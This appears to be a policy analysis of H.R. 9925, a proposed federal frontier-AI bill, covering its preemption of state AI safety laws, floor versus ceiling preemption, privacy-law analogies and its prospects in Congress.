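The bill would put more duties on larger developers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest developers would need a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions are good enough. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

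These duties go beyond California's SB 53 in some respects, since California requires no outside audit. For supporters of state regulation, the bill is therefore a much better trade than the White House framework.

### What Section 9 would displace

Section 9(b) contains the preemption clause. It says no state may adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in any of three areas:

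- risk transparency, meaning what a developer discloses about catastrophic risks and how it tests for and reduces them;
- third-party auditing and verification of a developer's work on those risks;
- incident reporting, meaning reports to a government about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. In July, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identified SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois as the laws the sponsors meant the clause to target.

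Under the savings clause, Section 9(c), states could keep generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, and laws on their own purchase and use of AI. They could regulate how deployers and users employ AI, for example through consumer protection, civil rights or privacy law, as long as they put no duties on developers over the training, evaluation or release of models. They could also keep laws written to protect minors from AI, which settles the doubt the White House framework left about companion chatbots.

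Section 9(b) of the bill would displace the requirements in Doug Fiefia's Utah proposal to publish safety protocols and report incidents, as far as they concern catastrophic risks. The proposal's protection for employees who disclose problems would probably survive, because the bill covers disclosures by developers, not by their staff. The bill's sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft, so employees would depend on state law for them.

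The wording of Section 9(b) could produce odd results. For example, a state might prohibit developers from releasing a model that fails their own safety test. This would burden developers more than having to publish the test results, but Section 9(b) does not seem to cover it because it requires no disclosure, outside audit or incident report. A developer could still argue that the state was obstructing the federal system, in which the Commerce Secretary decides when to suspend a model. If that argument failed, the state could forbid the release but could not require the developer to disclose the test results.

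The word "new" is also unclear. It probably means duties that federal law does not already impose. If it meant duties that states create after the bill passes, SB 53 would survive, and Trahan's office has said the clause is aimed at SB 53. On the likelier reading, New York might keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents because the bill sets the same one, though a developer would object to sending a second report to another government.

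Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, warns that courts could apply the clause to laws about ordinary harm to patients and consumers. The worry has some basis in the text. The first two areas are limited to catastrophic risks, but the third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," including the "material failure of a safety mitigation." If a state required the maker of a diagnostic AI to report each time a safeguard failed and a patient received the wrong dose, the maker could argue that Section 9(b) displaced the requirement.

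A judge might reject that reading, because the heading refers to "frontier AI" and the other listed incidents are much more serious. The sponsors could remove the doubt by limiting the third area to catastrophic risks as well.

### The gap before the federal duties begin

The preemption clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but most of the federal duties that replace the state laws would start later. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, California would lose its power to enforce SB 53's safety framework requirement that day. The Commerce Department would have until late December to write minimum standards for frameworks. Developers would not have to publish a framework or complete an audit until July 1, 2028. Licensed organizations would begin verifying the largest companies even later, up to a year after the department licensed the first organization able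 to do it.

ARI expects that market to take years to set up. Even a supporter of the bill, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready. Congress could easily do this by ending each state duty on the day the matching federal duty takes effect.

ARI's other complaint, that the bar never expires, is harder to fix without renegotiating the bargain. A permanent bar would prevent states from responding to a new danger in the three areas, however slowly Congress moved. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with half the computation, the department could not bring that company under the federal rules.

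The bill lets states help enforce it, which its critics tend to overlook. A state attorney general who opts in would receive the federal incident reports and could sue a developer for up to $1 million per day of violation. The state would have to give way if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation. States could no longer write their own rules for catastrophic risk, but they could still enforce the federal rules when a federal administration chose not to.

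### Trahan's floor

On November 19, Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that calls for "floor preemption." According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The full text of this version had not been published by the end of November, and it is unclear whether Obernolte supports the change. In a release from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, had praised the July bill for offering uniform standards instead of a state patchwork, but a floor would make the rules less uniform.

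Reporting deadlines show the difference. Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. H.R. 9925 gives the company 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, so its report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. One state requires its own report within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents.

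| What Congress enacts | State deadline of 24 hours | State deadline of 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, as in H.R. 9925 | Displaced, so the report is due Thursday | Displaced, so the report is due Thursday |
| Floor, as Trahan proposes | Stands, so the state gets a report on Tuesday | Displaced, so the report is due Thursday |
| Federal deadline with no preemption clause | Probably stands | Stands, but the federal report is still due Thursday |

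Under a ceiling, residents of the stricter state would lose two days' warning, but Californians would be better off, because 72 hours is shorter than 15 days. Whether a ceiling weakens protection depends on how high Congress sets it.

Without a preemption clause, a court would apply ordinary conflict preemption. The developer can obey both governments by reporting on Tuesday, so it would have to argue that the earlier deadline obstructs the federal one. It might argue, for example, that Congress chose 72 hours because engineers may need the first day to stop the theft. As in *Geier*, the airbag case, the argument would depend on whether Congress had deliberately struck a balance or merely set a minimum. A federal minimum that expressly preserved shorter state deadlines would largely settle the question.

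Federal and state law could conflict over secrecy. The bill lets developers report incidents confidentially. If federal law also ordered officials and developers to keep the details of an unrepaired weakness secret, and a state required developers to publish them immediately, no developer could obey both. Trahan's summary would need to specify whether the state law would still count as "more protective."

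### Who decides which law is more protective

Two federal privacy laws have used floors for more than twenty years, and they assign the decision differently.

The first is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rules displace a contrary state law unless the state law is "more stringent." Under federal regulations, a state law generally qualifies if, for instance, it forbids a disclosure that the federal rules would allow, or gives patients more access to their own records. Courts usually make the comparison when someone sues, and they compare particular provisions rather than whole statutes.

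In 2013 the Eleventh Circuit considered a Florida law that required nursing homes to release a dead resident's medical records to a spouse or certain others who asked. The court held that HIPAA displaced the Florida law because that law protected residents' privacy less than the federal rules did. Stricter state laws have remained in force. Many states give extra protection to mental health or HIV records, and a hospital chain operating in several of them must follow each state's rules.

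The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks to let customers opt out before the bank shares their personal financial information with most outside companies. States may protect customers more, and Congress let a federal agency, originally the FTC and now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, decide whether a state law does so.

California used the freedom in 2003 to require banks to get a customer's consent before sharing information with outside companies, and to let customers refuse sharing among a bank's affiliates. The consent requirement survived, but banks challenged the affiliate rule under a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which sets a ceiling on that subject. In 2005 the Ninth Circuit held that this ceiling displaced part of the affiliate rule. A floor in an AI statute would likewise not protect a state's law from a ceiling in another federal law.

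HIPAA's approach suits AI better in one respect, because a judge is less likely than a Commerce Department official to share an administration's hostility to state AI laws. If Congress let the department decide, an official could displace SB 53 by declaring it less protective than the federal rules. EPIC could no longer object that the department lacked authority, because Congress would have granted it.

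But the comparison is harder for AI than for medical privacy. Under HIPAA, more protection usually means fewer people see a patient's records or the patient has more control over them. AI safety has no single measure like this. Suppose a state required developers to publish every safety test in full, while the federal law let them withhold results that would help an attacker. Full publication would let outside researchers check the developers' work but also show criminals where a model is weak, so a judge could reasonably call either law more protective.

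Congress could avoid some of these disputes by listing the kinds of state law that qualify, such as those that set shorter deadlines, require more frequent audits or make more types of incidents reportable. It would probably need to address publication rules separately.

### The December panel and industry's complaint

Butler, Schruers and Fiefia disagreed on the December 1 panel about how far Congress should displace state AI laws, though they agreed that AI needs more oversight. EPIC had earlier said that federal law can set a strong floor for the states. Butler went a little further, saying that Congress should match the strongest protections that states have enacted. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve any direct clash, Keith reports.

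Butler's proposal would make federal law tougher than any single state's if Congress combined the shortest deadline, the strictest audit requirement and the best employee protection found in state laws. State laws would then matter less, because few legislatures would have a reason to exceed the federal standard at first. Developers would have to meet a high standard, but they would have nearly one set of rules to follow.

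A floor would give Schruers only part of the harmonized national approach he wants. A developer can satisfy several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest, but it cannot reconcile different definitions that way. If one state counts a failed attempt to steal model weights as an incident and another counts only a successful theft, the company has to study both laws before it knows what to report. A floor would leave that problem in place wherever states went beyond the federal law, as experience with HIPAA suggests some would.

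Small companies, which industry usually presents as the main victims of a patchwork, would gain little from either version. Section 9 mainly concerns companies that can afford to train frontier models. None of those is a small business in the ordinary sense, and they can afford lawyers in California, New York and Illinois. The laws most likely to trouble a small firm cover hiring software, chatbots and automated decisions, and H.R. 9925 leaves most of them alone. Helping small firms is therefore a poor reason to prefer a ceiling over a floor in this bill.

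Industry has a better argument about the models themselves, since a single state could still effectively set national safety policy by adopting rules stricter than the federal minimum. Supporters of strong regulation may welcome that, but Schruers and the White House want to avoid it.

Fiefia attacked a three-year preemption provision, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He seems to have meant the June draft, since H.R. 9925 has no time limit. His objection is stronger against a permanent ceiling and hardly applies to a floor, which would let states respond to new risks at any time.

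Fiefia's position is closer to H.R. 9925 than this criticism suggests. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November. It wants federal rules for national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yet Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session, including the safety protocols and incident reports that Section 9(b) would displace. His two positions are consistent if states may act on catastrophic risks until Congress does.

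### Clauses that displace any law that "relates to" a bill

The outcome also depends on the words that connect a preemption clause to its subject. In 2025, Butler warned about bills that displace any state law that "relates to" their provisions, and the Supreme Court's decisions on airlines and employee benefits give that warning good support.

In 1992 the Court held that the "related to" clause in the Airline Deregulation Act stopped states from using their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. Congress had not mentioned advertising, but the Court read "related to" to cover any law with a connection to fares.

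LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, says the airline statute and the AI moratorium differ in scope. Airlines are one industry with a fairly clear boundary, while hospitals, banks, schools and police departments all use AI. The same phrase would therefore displace many more state laws if Congress applied it to AI as a whole.

Congress used similar words in its 1974 statute on employee benefits. The Court read them broadly for years, then admitted in 1995 that, taken to the limit, "pre-emption would never run its course," because everything relates to everything else. It adopted a narrower reading and upheld a New York surcharge on hospital bills. But in 2016, even under the narrower reading, the Court held that the statute displaced a Vermont law requiring employers' self-funded health plans to report data on medical claims. Many state AI laws also impose reporting duties.

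Section 9(b) of H.R. 9925 is more carefully drafted. Its definitions use "relates to" several times, but they tie the phrase to catastrophic risks, so most consumer laws fall well outside them. One harder case is a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. xAI has already challenged that law, and under H.R. 9925 a developer could argue that the disclosure "relates to" the assessment of catastrophic risk because the information helps to show whether a model learned about dangerous viruses.

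A judge should probably reject that argument, because California did not write the law to prevent catastrophes. The judge would have a firmer basis for rejecting it if Congress displaced only state laws meant to reduce catastrophic risk. Butler's concern is a good reason to change particular words, but it does not show that every federal AI bill would endanger state consumer laws.

### What a Democratic House changes

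The bill has made little visible progress. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23, and LegiScan listed no further action by early September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

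Senate negotiators' September draft offers a different bargain that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Its supporters could argue that a stronger federal regulator justifies displacing more state law.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then choose the House committee chairs and decide which bills the House votes on. Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, so a new version is more likely to start from her proposed floor than from the July text.

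A House bill that sets a floor would still have to pass the Senate, however, where most legislation needs 60 votes. President Trump could then veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A floor would preserve the strictest parts of the California and New York laws, which is nearly the opposite of what he has asked Congress to do.

If Congress deadlocks, state AI laws will stay in force except where a court strikes one down, so House Democrats who like those laws have little reason to accept a ceiling. CCIA and its members need a federal statute to get uniform rules, and in exchange they may have to accept stronger duties for developers and perhaps a floor.
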